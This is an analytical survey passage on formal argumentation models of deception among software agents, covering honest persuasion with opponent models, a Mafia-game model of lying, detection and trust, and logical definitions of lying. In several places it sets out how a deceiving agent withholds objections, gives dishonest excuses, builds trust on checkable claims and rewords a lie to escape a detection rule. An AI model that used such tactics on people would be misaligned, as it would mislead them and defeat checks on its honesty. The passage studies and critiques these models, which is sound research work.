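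The laboratory example first appeared in Yokohama and Takahashi's *What should an agent know not to fail in persuasion?*, which models honest persuasion. Its agents may assert only what they accept, and they use their opponent models to choose among those claims. Alice has two honest reasons for applying, because she likes both strict and generous professors. For Bob, generosity is a reason to apply, but strictness is a stronger reason not to. Alice therefore wins if she mentions only Charlie's generosity, but loses if she mentions that he is strict, even if she adds that he is generous.

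Alice withholds the fact that Charlie is strict, but she says nothing she does not accept. She uses her opponent model to decide what to withhold. In the later paper, the hearer can use the same kind of model for defence.

### Two frameworks for each agent

Alice and Bob each have their own argumentation framework and a model of the other's. At the start, each model contains only arguments that both agents know. Bob's model of Alice may omit arguments she knows, because he leaves out any he is not sure she knows. He also builds the model from his own knowledge, so it cannot contain an argument that is new to him.

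Takahashi and Yokohama also assume a universal framework that contains every argument anyone could construct from the available information. Each agent's framework contains some of these arguments and all the attacks between them. When an agent hears a new argument, it adds every attack between that argument and those it already has. Alice therefore cannot mention Charlie's strictness while hiding its relevance, or announce a spurious attack.

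This is attack-omniscience. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, describe the model as relaxing that assumption, but the definitions do not support this.

### Assert, suspect and excuse

The agents take turns, and each turn consists of one argument and one of three acts. Alice opens by asserting the argument she wants Bob to accept. After that, the following rules apply to both agents:

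| Act | When an agent may use it with argument A |
|---|---|
| Assert | A attacks something the other agent has said, according to the agent's own framework. The agent has not asserted A before, and the other agent has not just voiced a suspicion. |
| Suspect | A attacks something the other agent has said, according to the agent's model of the other. A is not out in that model, and the other agent has not just voiced a suspicion. |
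| Excuse | The other agent has just voiced a suspicion, and A attacks the argument it used, according to the agent's own framework. That attack is not part of a cycle of attacks. |

To suspect A is to say, "I think you used your argument while hiding A." If an agent could either assert or suspect, suspicion takes priority. The other agent must immediately respond to a suspicion with an excuse.

These rules allow dishonesty because none of them requires a speaker to accept the argument it gives. However, the argument must already be in the speaker's framework. As in Sakama's game, agents can misuse the arguments they have but cannot make up new ones.

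After each move, the hearer adds the argument to its own framework and to its model of the speaker. The speaker adds the argument to its model of the hearer but doesn't change its own framework. If a new argument combines with what an agent already knows to produce further arguments, the agent adds those too. The laboratory scenarios leave out this last step.

A dialogue can end in two ways. If an agent cannot give an excuse, the dialogue stops and that agent counts as dishonest, even if it has been honest. Otherwise the agents continue until neither can assert or suspect anything more. Alice has then persuaded Bob if her opening argument is labelled "in" in Bob's own framework, rather than in his model of Alice.

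### Dishonest arguments and suspicious arguments

An argument is *dishonest* if it is not "in" according to the speaker's own framework when the speaker gives it. It is *suspicious* if the hearer adds it to their model of the speaker and it is not "in" according to that model. A suspicious argument is *cleared* if it later becomes "in" according to the same model.

Takahashi and Yokohama say they cover only withholding, which Caminada calls deception, and leave lies and bluffs for future work. However, their definition of a dishonest argument also covers what Caminada calls lies. In Kokusho and Takahashi's version of the example, in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (2018), Alice recommends Charlie for his generosity even though she knows he is not generous. They describe her as hiding this fact, but most people would say she is lying.

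The definition is also more lenient than the opening story suggests. Alice can withhold both a serious objection and her answer to it and still count as honest, as long as she accepts that answer.

### The laboratory in three scenarios

The first two scenarios use five arguments:

- A: apply to Charlie's laboratory, because he is generous.
- B: Charlie is strict, and Bob does not like strict professors. This attacks A.
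- C: Charlie is not strict, because he gave Alice an excellent grade for a report that was not very good. This attacks B.
- D: some students failed. This attacks C.
- P: apply even though Charlie is strict, because he can help with Bob's promotion. This also attacks B.

Alice knows all five arguments. Nothing attacks D or P, so both are in. D attacks C and P attacks B, so C and B are out. A is in because its only attacker, B, is out. Bob's model of Alice contains only A, B and D. Nothing attacks B in that model, so B is in and A is out.

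In the first scenario, Alice asserts A. The argument is honest, because A is in for her, but suspicious to Bob, who suspects her of hiding B. Alice gives C as an excuse, even though C is out in her own framework. Bob adds C to his model of her, where D already attacks it, so C is out, B is still in and A is still out. He now suspects her of hiding D. Alice has nothing that attacks D, so the dialogue ends and she counts as dishonest.

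Alice's opening argument, A, was honest, and she also had an honest excuse, P. Bob catches her only because she defended A with a dishonest argument, C. By the time he raises D, she can no longer use P, because an excuse must attack the argument Bob has just raised. Neither A nor C is ever cleared, so Bob has as much reason to doubt A as to doubt C.

In the second scenario, Alice answers Bob's first suspicion with P instead. Bob adds P to his model of her. Nothing in that model attacks P, so P is in, B is out and A is in, and Bob has nothing left to suspect. He can still assert any objections he knows but does not expect Alice to know. If he has none, she has persuaded him.

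The third scenario starts like the first, but Alice knows two more arguments. E, which attacks D, is that the failures are just a rumour, because a notice showed that all the students passed the exam. F attacks E. Takahashi and Yokohama do not say what F is, but it could be that the notice was about a different exam. For Alice, F is in, so E is out, D is in and C is out. P still makes B out and A in.

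Alice again answers B with C, and Bob again suspects her of hiding D. This time she gives E as an excuse. Bob's model of her does not contain F, so in that model E is in, D is out, C is in, B is out and A is in. Alice has given two dishonest excuses in a row, and Bob no longer suspects anything.

Between them, the scenarios contain all four combinations of dishonesty and suspicion:

| Alice's argument | Alice's own label | Label in Bob's model after she says it | Result |
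|---|---|---|---|
| A (generous) | in | out | honest but suspicious |
| C (excellent grade) | out | out | dishonest and suspicious |
| P (promotion) | in | in | honest and not suspicious |
| E (everyone passed) | out | in | dishonest but not suspicious |

Bob suspects the honest argument A because he does not know that Alice has an answer to B. He also does not know that she has a reason to reject the dishonest argument E, so he trusts it.

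### Why an honest speaker has an honest excuse

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that if Bob suspects an argument that Alice has just given honestly, she has an honest excuse.

Suppose Alice's argument is A, and Bob suspects her of hiding B, which attacks A in his model of her. That model contains only things she actually knows, so B is in her own framework and attacks A there too. Alice labels A in, so she must label its attacker B out. She therefore accepts some argument that attacks B, and she can give it as her excuse. Bob's suspicion does not change her labels, because she already knew B. If he then suspects the excuse, the same reasoning applies.

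The result shows that if Alice cannot answer a suspicion Bob raises about her latest statement, she did not accept that statement when she made it. Bob can therefore question her as much as he likes without wrongly concluding that she was dishonest.

The proof does not account for the rule that an excuse must not be part of a cycle of attacks. Suppose Bob objects that Charlie is strict with everyone, and Alice's only reply is that the laboratory technician says Charlie is not. Someone might object that the technician is biased, because Charlie lets him get away with everything. Alice knows this is wrong, because Charlie has no authority over the technician.

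The attacks form a cycle. The technician's word attacks Bob's objection, which attacks the charge of bias, since a professor who is strict with everyone does not let anyone get away with everything. The charge of bias in turn attacks the technician's word. Alice's labels are still clear: the charge of bias and Bob's objection are out, and the technician's word and her recommendation are in. She has been honest and has an honest reply, but the rule against cycles forbids her to use it, so she counts as dishonest. The result holds if the speaker's framework contains no cycles.

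The proof also covers only suspicions about the argument Alice has just given, while the rules let Bob suspect anything she has said. The difference matters once Bob tells her something new. Suppose Alice has never heard that Charlie is strict and recommends him in good faith. Bob does not think she knows he is strict, so he simply asserts B. Alice has no reply and passes, a move that Kokusho and Takahashi add. B is now in Bob's model of Alice because he has just told her, so the rules let him suspect her of hiding it. She has no excuse and counts as dishonest for concealing it.

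Kokusho and Takahashi noticed in their simulations that an agent with no initial model of its opponent could detect dishonesty, because it could come to suspect the opponent of withholding an argument that the agent itself had asserted. They call this counter-intuitive, but do not mention that it can also lead the agent to judge an honest speaker dishonest. Bob would avoid this mistake if he checked his suspicion against what he thought Alice knew when she spoke.

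### How a speaker can clear herself dishonestly

The second result gives a condition under which a speaker, honest or not, can clear a suspicious argument. Takahashi and Yokohama arrange the speaker's framework as a tree like Black and Hunter's, with her opening argument at the root. The levels alternate between arguments for her side and for the other side. A plan for the speaker includes every attack the hearer could make and one reply to each.

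Alice can clear her argument if she has a plan that answers every challenge in Bob's model of her, including those that only become relevant because of her own replies. For example, D has nothing to attack until she says C. If she follows the plan, she always has an excuse, and Bob eventually runs out of challenges. Every line of argument in his model then ends with a reply from her side. Labelling the tree from the bottom up marks these final replies "in" and the challenges they attack "out", and so on up the tree until A is marked "in".

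This reasoning does not depend on whether Alice accepts her replies. Without P, her opening argument in the third scenario would be dishonest too, because nothing she accepts would defeat B. The dialogue would be the same, and Bob would clear A even though every argument she gave was dishonest.

The condition shows that a successful series of excuses exists, but Alice may not be able to find it, because it depends on Bob's model of her. She has a model of what Bob knows, but not of what he thinks she knows. When she gives E, she cannot tell whether Bob knows that she knows F. If he does, he will suspect her of hiding F, and she will have no excuse.

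Alice does not run this risk with P. Nothing in her framework attacks P, and Bob's model of her contains nothing from outside that framework, so he cannot suspect her of withholding an argument against it. An honest speaker whose framework has no cycles can therefore defend herself without knowing what the hearer thinks she knows. A dishonest speaker depends on gaps in the hearer's model of her, and a recursive model like that of Rienstra and colleagues could help her estimate where those gaps are.

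Avoiding suspicion does not guarantee that Alice persuades Bob. Suppose Bob knows F but does not think Alice does. He does not find E suspicious, because F is missing from his model of her. In his own framework, though, F makes E out, so D is in, C is out, B is in and A is out. If Alice has no further reply, Bob will reject her recommendation.

### What happens if the assumptions fail

Both results depend on the assumption that Bob never overestimates what Alice knows. Suppose he believes everyone has heard of Charlie's strictness, when in fact Alice has not. She recommends Charlie in good faith, and Bob suspects her of hiding B. The proof that she has an honest excuse fails because B was never in her framework, so she has no reply and counts as dishonest.

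Yokohama and Takahashi justify the assumption by saying that an agent can predict that others share common sense and widely known facts, and should leave out anything it is unsure about. This suits a cautious hearer, but Hadjinikolis and colleagues' method adds arguments that an opponent only probably knows. If Bob used it, he would catch more hidden arguments but also accuse more innocent people. Takahashi and Yokohama leave the case of an inaccurate model for future work.

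Bob's model of Alice is also limited to what he knows himself. Someone buying a used car from an owner of ten years can be fairly sure that the owner knows of some fault, without knowing what it is. The model cannot represent this common kind of suspicion, because the buyer would have to name the argument that the owner is hiding. Rienstra and colleagues come closer to representing it with their virtual arguments, although they designed these to help an agent choose its own moves.

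Kokusho and Takahashi also assume that both agents use grounded semantics, and they acknowledge that what counts as dishonest depends on this choice. Suppose Alice has heard from one friend that Charlie is generous and from another that he is mean, and has no reason to believe one over the other. As in the Nixon diamond, grounded semantics leaves both arguments undecided, so recommending Charlie for his generosity is dishonest. Under preferred semantics, Alice could accept either argument, and one could reasonably call the same recommendation honest.

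Under preferred semantics, honest speakers would also lose their guaranteed excuse in one of the simplest disputes. If Bob suspects Alice of hiding the report that Charlie is mean, her only reply is to repeat that he is generous. The rules forbid this reply because the two arguments attack each other, which makes it part of a cycle. If Alice used preferred semantics but Bob used a stricter standard, that difference alone would make her recommendation suspicious to him.

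Finally, the results assume two agents who take turns. In the first scenario, whether Bob catches Alice depends on how he uses his turn. After she gives the dishonest excuse C, the 2016 rules would let him raise B again instead of moving on to D, and she could then switch to P and clear her name. In an ordinary conversation, she could clear her name even if he moved on to D, by admitting that Charlie is strict and mentioning the promotion.

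Arisaka and colleagues point out that the model also leaves out how detected deception affects trust. If Alice fails to give an excuse, the dialogue ends, so Bob never has to decide whether to believe anything else she says.

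## Deception and trust among three or more agents

In Takahashi and Yokohama's dialogues, Bob is both the agent Alice wants to persuade and the one who might detect her lie. Many deceptions involve more agents, and these roles can then belong to different people. A witness who lies in court may face a lawyer who knows the truth and a jury that does not, and the lie works if the jury believes it. A hearer may also have to choose between two speakers who each call the other a liar.

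Arisaka and colleagues model this situation with manipulable multi-agent argumentation. Any agent may announce arguments it rejects and attacks it does not believe hold. The agents need not take turns, and each may use its own semantics. Every agent has something to win and also judges what the others say.

### The Mafia endgame

Their example comes from Mafia, a party game in which a hidden killer tries to outlast the other players, who vote on whom to eliminate. The three remaining players are the killer and two civilians, one of whom may be a detective, who knows everyone's role. The killer knows that the other two are civilians, but not whether one of them is a detective. An ordinary civilian knows only his own role.

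At the end of the game, each player names a suspect. If two players name the third, that player's team loses. The players are Kurt, the killer; Dana, the detective; and Colin, an ordinary civilian. Dana and Colin are on the same team, but only Dana knows it. She will name Kurt, and Kurt will name her if he can get Colin to do the same, so the outcome depends on whom Colin believes.

The model uses nine arguments, each belonging to one player:

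| Argument | Player | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Kurt | Kurt is the killer | knows it |
| a2 | Kurt | Kurt is the detective | lie |
| a3 | Kurt | Dana is the killer | lie |
| a4 | Dana | Dana is the detective | knows it |
| a5 | Dana | Kurt is the killer | knows it |
| a6 | Dana | Colin is a civilian | knows it |
| a7 | Colin | Colin is a civilian | knows it |
| a8 | Colin | Kurt is the killer | guess |
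| a9 | Colin | Dana is the killer | guess |

The claim that Kurt is the killer appears three times because the model treats it as a different argument depending on who makes it. Dana knows it is true, while Colin would only be guessing.

The players then make four announcements. Colin first guesses that Dana is the killer, though he could equally have guessed Kurt. Dana replies that she is the detective, which attacks Colin's guess, and that Kurt is the killer. Kurt answers that he is the detective and Dana is the killer. Dana repeats that Kurt is the killer and points out that this attacks both of his claims.

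| Announcement | New public attacks | What the public framework supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Colin: a9 | none | {a9} |
| 2. Dana: a4, a5 | a4 attacks a9 | {a4, a5} |
| 3. Kurt: a2, a3 | a3 attacks a4 and a5 | {a2, a3, a9} |
| 4. Dana: a5 again | a5 attacks a2 and a3 | {a4, a5} or {a2, a3, a9} |

After Kurt's reply, no public argument attacks a2 or a3, so both are in. As a result, a4 and a5 are out, and Colin's guess, a9, is in again because its only attacker is out. Dana's second announcement makes a3 and a5 attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond. Preferred semantics then allows either side's account, while grounded semantics accepts no arguments.

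Kurt keeps a1 to himself. He knows that it attacks his claim to be the detective, and that it and a3 attack each other.

### What each player sees

The players see different parts of the dispute, so the model uses several frameworks. The *global framework*, written F_G, contains all the players' arguments and the attacks between them. It also contains Kurt's lies and the attacks he announces, so it is not a record of the truth. The *public framework*, F_pub, contains only what someone has announced.

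Each player e also has a *local framework*, f(e), which consists of the player's own arguments, everything announced, and anything else the player knows. Colin's local framework does not include a1, but Dana's does, because a detective knows that the killer knows his own role.

Players know every attack among their own arguments but can miss others, so the model does not assume attack-omniscience. Colin's argument a8 is that Kurt is the killer, and Kurt's a2 is that he himself is the detective. These cannot both be true, yet Arisaka and colleagues list no attack between them. A player may announce an attack to or from another player's argument, as Dana does in her second announcement. Players may not announce another player's argument or repeat an announcement without adding anything.

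Finally, each player has a model of every other player's framework. Dana's model of Kurt must include everything public and every argument of his that she knows about, so it includes a1. It cannot include anything she is unaware of, and Bob's model of Alice has the same limitation.

Bob's model of Alice, however, contained only arguments that she knew. Arisaka and colleagues drop this requirement because it is too restrictive for three players. They want Dana to be able to hold beliefs, possibly wrong, about which of Colin's arguments Kurt knows. Each player can also be wrong about which semantics the others use.

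### Facts before claims

The frameworks alone are an odd model of what Kurt thinks. If he applies preferred semantics to his local framework after the fourth announcement, he finds two acceptable sets, {a1, a4, a5} and {a2, a3, a9}. In the second, he is the detective and Dana is the killer. Kurt made this story up, so he has no reason to consider it.

Arisaka and colleagues therefore let each player rank facts above all other arguments, which share a single lower rank. They call this ranking an *intra-agent preference* because it compares arguments within one agent's framework. An argument counts as a fact for a player if that player knows that some player knows it to be true.

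If x attacks y but the player ranks y above x, the player reverses the attack, so that y attacks x. If the two arguments already attack each other, the player keeps only the attack from the higher-ranked one. Giving the player an unspoken extra argument against x, such as "I doubt it without evidence", could have a similar effect without reversing any attacks.

For Kurt, a1 is a fact and a3 is not, so a1 attacks a3 but a3 no longer attacks a1. This leaves only {a1, a4, a5}, in which he is the killer. Dana knows that a1, a4 and a5 are facts. When Kurt announces that a3 attacks a4 and a5, she reverses both attacks, and his accusation is rejected. The only fact Colin knows is his own role, which nobody disputes, so his framework does not change.

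This protects people who know the facts from spurious attacks, but reversing an attack can go too far. Suppose a car buyer knows that a car was in a crash. The seller truthfully says that the car has a new engine, and claims that this shows it was never in a crash. The buyer didn't know about the engine, so the buyer ranks the claim about it below the crash and reverses the attack. The crash now attacks the claim about the engine, and the buyer rejects that claim, even though a crash is no reason to doubt that the engine is new. It would be better for the buyer to delete the attack.

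### How Dana catches Kurt

To test Kurt's reply, Dana compares what he presents as acceptable in public with what she thinks he accepts. The first comes from the public framework, which already includes his reply, and the second from her model of him. The test has four steps:

1. Take both frameworks and adjust their attacks, giving priority to the facts that Dana thinks Kurt knows.
2. Work out the acceptable sets of each framework, using the semantics that Dana thinks Kurt uses.
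3. Remove everything from these sets except the arguments Kurt has just announced.
4. Compare the results.

In the public framework after Kurt's reply, a3 attacks a4 and a5, and a4 attacks a9. Dana credits Kurt with only one fact, a1, which is not public, so there is nothing to adjust. The acceptable set is {a2, a3, a9}.

Dana's model of Kurt contains the same arguments and attacks, plus a1. After the adjustment, a1 attacks a2 and a3, and nothing attacks a1. So a1 is in, a2 and a3 are out, a4 and a5 are in, and a9 is out, which makes the acceptable set {a1, a4, a5}. Neither framework has a cycle of attacks, so Dana gets the same sets whichever semantics she thinks Kurt uses.

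Kurt has just announced a2 and a3. Removing all other arguments leaves {a2, a3} from the public framework and the empty set from Dana's model of Kurt. So Kurt is publicly presenting both arguments as acceptable, but Dana thinks he accepts neither.

A framework may have several acceptable sets, so the general rule compares two lists of sets. Let P be the list that remains after step 3 for the public framework, and let M be the corresponding list for the observer's model of the speaker.

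| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Dishonest | P and M have no set in common |
| Honest | P and M are identical, and the observer thinks the speaker knows every newly announced argument for a fact |
| Undetermined | anything else |

In Kurt's case, P contains only {a2, a3} and M contains only the empty set. P and M share no member, so Dana judges him dishonest.

The order of the steps matters. If Dana began by removing everything except a2 and a3, she would lose a1, which is her reason for thinking that Kurt rejects them. Since a2 and a3 don't attack each other, she would conclude that he accepts both and miss the lie.

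She also needs to put facts first, at least if she thinks Kurt uses preferred semantics. Without that adjustment, a1 and a3 attack each other in her model, which then has two acceptable sets, {a1, a4, a5} and {a2, a3, a9}. M would contain {a2, a3} as well as the empty set, and it would overlap with P. The verdict would be undetermined, because the test could not rule out that Kurt is sincerely unsure whether he is the killer.

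An honest verdict requires more than the absence of a contradiction. Arisaka and colleagues imagine that instead of lying, Kurt says, "I am the killer". Dana knows that he knows this, and the statement is acceptable both in public and in her model of him, so she judges him honest. Colin cannot tell whether the confession is true, so for him it is undetermined. Requiring the listener to know that the speaker knows the claim is true prevents a guess that merely seems acceptable from being judged honest. This is stricter than Takahashi and Yokohama's definition, under which a speaker is honest about any argument the speaker accepts.

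### Who learns what from the test

Each of the four announcements has two observers, so the rule gives eight verdicts. If each observer credits the speaker only with what is public and with whichever of the speaker's arguments the observer knows about, every verdict is undetermined except Dana's judgement of Kurt's reply.

Dana knows that Colin's opening guess is wrong, but she has no reason to think he rejects it, and she does not think he knows it for a fact. When Dana says that Kurt is the killer, Kurt knows she is right but cannot judge her honest, because she might be an ordinary civilian bluffing about being the detective. Colin cannot judge either of them, because everything they say about each other is new to him.

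The test therefore reveals Kurt's lie only to Dana, who already knew he was the killer. Colin needs the result, but Dana can only announce another argument, and he has to decide whether to believe that one too.

The same holds beyond the example. To judge a statement dishonest, an observer needs a model of the speaker in which something defeats the statement. To judge it honest, the observer must already think that the speaker knows it for a fact. An observer who knows only what the speakers announce about the subject will normally reach neither verdict. Arisaka and colleagues chose a cautious rule, which gives little help to these uninformed hearers, whom a liar would choose as targets.

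### Whom Colin believes

After the fourth announcement, Colin has two stories to choose from. In one, Dana is the detective and Kurt is the killer ({a4, a5}). In the other, the roles are reversed ({a2, a3, a9}). The second story matches Colin's original guess, but this does not help him choose, because the model does not count how many players support a claim.

If all three players are strangers, Arisaka and colleagues say that Colin will probably just have to pick one. If he has played with the others before, he can judge them by their records. Each player rates every other player's trustworthiness with a whole number, where a higher number means more trust. For example, v(Colin, Dana) is Colin's trust in Dana.

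These numbers give Colin an *inter-agent preference* for the arguments of players he trusts more. This preference applies only when two arguments from different players attack each other in public and Colin knows neither for a fact. He then keeps only the attack from the more trusted player's argument.

The only such pair is a3 and a5. Suppose v(Colin, Dana) is higher than v(Colin, Kurt). Colin then keeps a5's attack on a3 and drops a3's attack on a5. Nothing attacks a5 any more, so it is in. It makes a2 and a3 out, which puts a4 in and a9 out. Colin therefore accepts {a4, a5} and names Kurt, and the civilians win.

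If Colin trusts Kurt more, he keeps a3's attack on a5 instead. Then a4 and a5 are out, and Colin accepts {a2, a3, a9} and names Dana. Kurt names her too, and Colin has helped his own team lose. The arguments and what Colin knows about the players' roles are the same in both cases.

Only the order of the trust values matters. If Colin trusts Kurt one point more than Dana, he accepts Kurt's whole story, just as he would if the difference were a thousand points. This holds even if he uses grounded semantics, the most cautious kind. Without trust, he would accept neither story. Once he has removed one of the two attacks, however, the framework has no cycle, and grounded semantics lets him accept or reject every argument.

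Trust also has no effect if a player fails to announce a counterattack. After Kurt's reply, and before Dana speaks again, a3 attacks a5 but no publicly announced argument attacks a3. The attack is not mutual, so Colin's preference does not apply. He accepts Kurt's story even if he trusts Dana completely and Kurt not at all. To prevent this, Dana has to state the seemingly obvious objection that she cannot be the killer if Kurt is. As in Dung's example about the two warring countries, the player who speaks last has an advantage.

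### How verdicts change trust

Each player updates these numbers after every announcement. If the verdict is undetermined, the observer's trust in the speaker stays the same. After an honest verdict it may rise or stay the same, and after a dishonest verdict it may fall or stay the same. Arisaka and colleagues leave open how much it changes, so players whose trust never changed would still satisfy the definition.

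In the endgame, only Dana's trust in Kurt can fall. Colin's judgement of Kurt's reply is undetermined, so his trust in Kurt, v(Colin, Kurt), does not change. Kurt's lie therefore cannot lose him the support of Colin, the only player whose vote he needs.

Trust plays no part in detecting deception. Dana would reach the same verdict on Kurt if he were her best friend. Arisaka and colleagues explain that trust is a subjective bias that observers should keep out of judgements about honesty as far as possible. Colin can consider a player's record when he decides what to accept, because he has already used every fact he knows and would otherwise have nothing more to go on.

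Trust should also be kept separate from verdicts because a player with a low trust score would otherwise be more likely to be judged dishonest, which would lower the score further. One unlucky verdict could then ruin an honest player's reputation, and later verdicts would seem to confirm it.

Bias can still enter through the starting numbers. The model does not specify where these come from, and undetermined verdicts never correct them. If Colin begins by trusting Kurt for no good reason, and never knows enough to judge what Kurt says, he can keep trusting him however often Kurt deceives him.

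### Earning trust in order to lie

A player can gain an observer's trust only by saying things that the observer already thinks the player knows. If Colin announced that he was a civilian, Dana would judge him honest, because she knows from her role that he is one. Kurt could not judge him honest, since for all he knows Colin is the detective. The announcement can therefore raise Dana's trust in Colin, but she learns nothing new from it.

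Judging a source by the claims one can check is reasonable if the source is about as honest on the claims one cannot check. People often judge a newspaper this way, by how it covers subjects they know well, and then rely on it for the rest. A used-car seller who understands the model would point out every scratch the buyer can see in order to be judged honest, and then lie about a past crash that the buyer cannot check.

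The trust mechanism also makes some deceptions more effective. In the car example, the seller's spurious attack, "a car that runs this well cannot have been in a serious crash", left a cautious buyer undecided about buying. Suppose a mechanic now tells the buyer about the crash. The mechanic's argument attacks the seller's recommendation, and the seller announces an attack in the other direction. A buyer who trusts the seller more than the mechanic keeps only the seller's attack, so the buyer accepts the recommendation, rejects the argument about the crash, and buys the car. A buyer who had found the crash in a public register would be safe, because trust never overrides a known fact.

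A single number also fails to distinguish between kinds of trust. In Amgoud and Demolombe's terms, verdicts of honesty and dishonesty are evidence about a player's *sincerity*. To decide whether to accept a claim, Colin also needs to know about the player's *competence*. In a larger game, an ordinary civilian with a perfect record might guess one way while a detective with a slightly worse record says the opposite. Anyone who trusts the civilian more will follow the guess, even though the detective knows the answer. Amgoud and Demolombe's system can distinguish the two kinds of trust but does not update them after each statement. Other researchers treat trust as a degree of certainty. One could express this as a probability, which would at least let Colin distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

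### How to lie and avoid the verdict

Even Dana, who knows what Kurt is doing, catches him only because of how he phrases his lie. Suppose he makes the same two claims in his reply but concedes that Dana's accusation attacks them, saying in effect, "I am the detective and she is the killer, though if she were right, I would be wrong." The rules allow this because a player may announce attacks from another player's arguments.

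The public framework is now the same as it would otherwise have been after Dana's second announcement, and its acceptable sets are {a4, a5} and {a2, a3, a9}. Step 3 reduces these to the empty set and {a2, a3}. Dana's model of Kurt still gives only the empty set. The two lists now have the empty set in common, so the verdict is undetermined. The concession leaves Kurt no worse off, because Dana was about to announce the same attacks herself.

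Kurt would also escape if he lied as before and repeated the lie after Dana's second announcement, adding a new attack to satisfy the rule against repetition. Dana would judge the lie dishonest the first time but not the second, although Kurt's beliefs would be the same both times.

The rule takes the outcome of the whole public debate as what Kurt claims. This works only until somebody contests his claims. The public framework then supports a set in which they fail, and the rule treats Kurt as if he had presented that set as acceptable too. Arisaka and colleagues defend the rule by saying that deception is not certain if the lists overlap. That makes sense for a speaker who leaves both possibilities open, but Kurt has committed to one by saying that he is the detective.

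A simple fix is for Dana to check whether any acceptable set in her model of Kurt contains everything he has just asserted. None does, however many objections he concedes, so she would judge him dishonest every time. This check assumes that players endorse whatever they announce, which is true in Mafia but not in a cooperative inquiry, where agents also mention arguments they reject.

Kurt could also avoid claiming a role and reply that Dana may be bluffing, which contradicts nothing he knows, or he could say nothing. The rule checks only announcements, so an observer can't use it to judge a player who withholds an argument by staying silent. An observer can use it to judge a player who recommends something while withholding an objection, but only if the observer knows that the player knows the objection.

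The rule checks only the newest announcement. Suppose Kurt lies to Colin, and everyone shows their role cards when the game ends. Colin now knows that Kurt lied, but the definitions don't lower his trust in Kurt, because Kurt has not announced anything new. Trust is most useful when people play repeatedly, and in practice players learn who lied mainly from what is revealed afterwards. A version of the model for repeated games would need to recheck earlier announcements whenever an observer learns a new fact.

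### When the observer is wrong

The rule can also misclassify an honest player as dishonest, because Dana's model of Colin may include arguments he does not know. Suppose she wrongly assumes that Colin has already worked out that she is the detective, and adds a4 and its attack on a9 to her model of him. When he sincerely guesses that she is the killer, a9 is acceptable in public but out in her model. The two lists have nothing in common, so she judges him dishonest.

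This problem arises from letting players overestimate what others know, which Takahashi and Yokohama rule out. Arisaka and colleagues' model can represent Dana's mistake, which is realistic, but they prove nothing about how often honest players would suffer from it. Their results are about whether the model is well defined. For example, they show that such systems exist and that every valid announcement changes something.

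A wrong belief about another agent's semantics can have the same effect. Suppose an observer knows that Colin has two equally good guesses, a8 and a9, and hears him announce only a9. If the observer thinks Colin uses preferred semantics, then a9 is in one of his acceptable sets, and the verdict is undetermined. If the observer thinks Colin uses grounded semantics, the two guesses block each other and Colin accepts neither, so the observer judges him dishonest for announcing a9.

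Arisaka and colleagues want to avoid this sort of mistake. They criticise Sakama's detection method because it can judge a player like Colin deceptive when he has only changed his mind. Their own rule is more lenient towards him only if the observers know what he knows and how he reasons.

### The promised experiments

How much these problems matter depends on how often they come up in real games, and finding that out takes experiments. Arisaka and colleagues say they left their experiments on strategy to an extended version of the paper, partly for lack of space. That version does not seem to have appeared.

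The closest follow-up, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, is *Incorporating Argumentation into Reinforcement Learning for Werewolf Game* (Hagiwara, Moustafa and Ito, 2020). They used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to train a program to play a three-player version of Werewolf, a game much like Mafia, against agents that follow fixed rules. Such programs have difficulty with conversation in ordinary language, so Hagiwara and colleagues represented the discussion as an argumentation framework and gave that to the program as its view of the game.

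The program is evaluated by how often it wins. A win rate can show whether an argumentation framework is a useful summary of a conversation, but it does not measure whether observers can tell liars from honest players. Measuring that would require counting how often the observers' verdicts are right and varying how much the observers know about one another.

A Japanese master's thesis, *エージェント間の連携ネットワークにおける信じられる論証の集合の特定* (roughly, "Identifying sets of believed arguments in networks of cooperating agents"; 清水, 2024), also studies concealment in this kind of game. Its starting point is that villagers in Werewolf get closer to winning by sharing what they know, while werewolves have to distort the discussion. An algorithm starts with all the arguments in a debate and removes some to find which ones must be missing for others to accept a given claim.

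In the Mafia endgame, if Dana's argument a5 disappeared after her second announcement, no public argument would attack Kurt's claims, and Colin would accept them however little he trusted Kurt. But a5 belongs to Dana, so Kurt cannot withhold it. The best he can do is attack it and hope that Colin trusts him more than he trusts Dana.

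## Deception as an intended change in the hearer's beliefs

When Kurt says that Dana is the killer, he can hope to convince only Colin, not Dana. Arisaka and colleagues' test does not take into account his aim of convincing Colin. Other researchers think a speaker deceives by trying to give a hearer a belief that the speaker thinks is false. On this view, an estate agent who names an absurd price as a joke is not deceiving anyone, but even a true statement may be deceptive if the agent makes it to give a buyer a false belief.

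### Lying and deceiving in logic

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, drew up a list of conditions from the philosophical literature and checked logical definitions against it. Under these conditions, a liar makes a statement to someone, believes it to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. The lie does not have to succeed, so an estate agent can still lie about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter and sees through the claim.

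A deceiver must succeed in making the hearer believe something false, and must supply the evidence that leads to that belief. This does not require a statement. An estate agent could deceive a customer by dressing like an expert, or by truthfully remarking that the floor shines brightly, so that the customer infers that it is of high quality.

Logicians write these conditions with operators for communication (C), belief (B) and intention (I). Caminada's definition of a lie becomes C_i p ∧ B_i ¬p, which mentions neither a hearer nor an intention. In 2010 Sakama, Caminada and Herzig added both:

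C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p

Under this definition, i lies to j when i tells j that p, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. Heidenreich finds that it was the first of the reviewed definitions of lying to meet every condition. O'Neill's earlier definition fails because the liar intends only that the hearer think the speaker is sincere.

The false belief need not be new. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a definition from the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan that lists eight ways to deceive. A deceiver may cause someone to gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true one or fail to gain a true one, or may allow any of these to happen.

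### A dealer who simulates the buyer

A deceiver can work backwards from the belief it wants to create to the words that would create it. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built such an agent in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Like Alice and Bob, the agent has an opponent model, but its model contains beliefs and inference rules instead of arguments and attacks.

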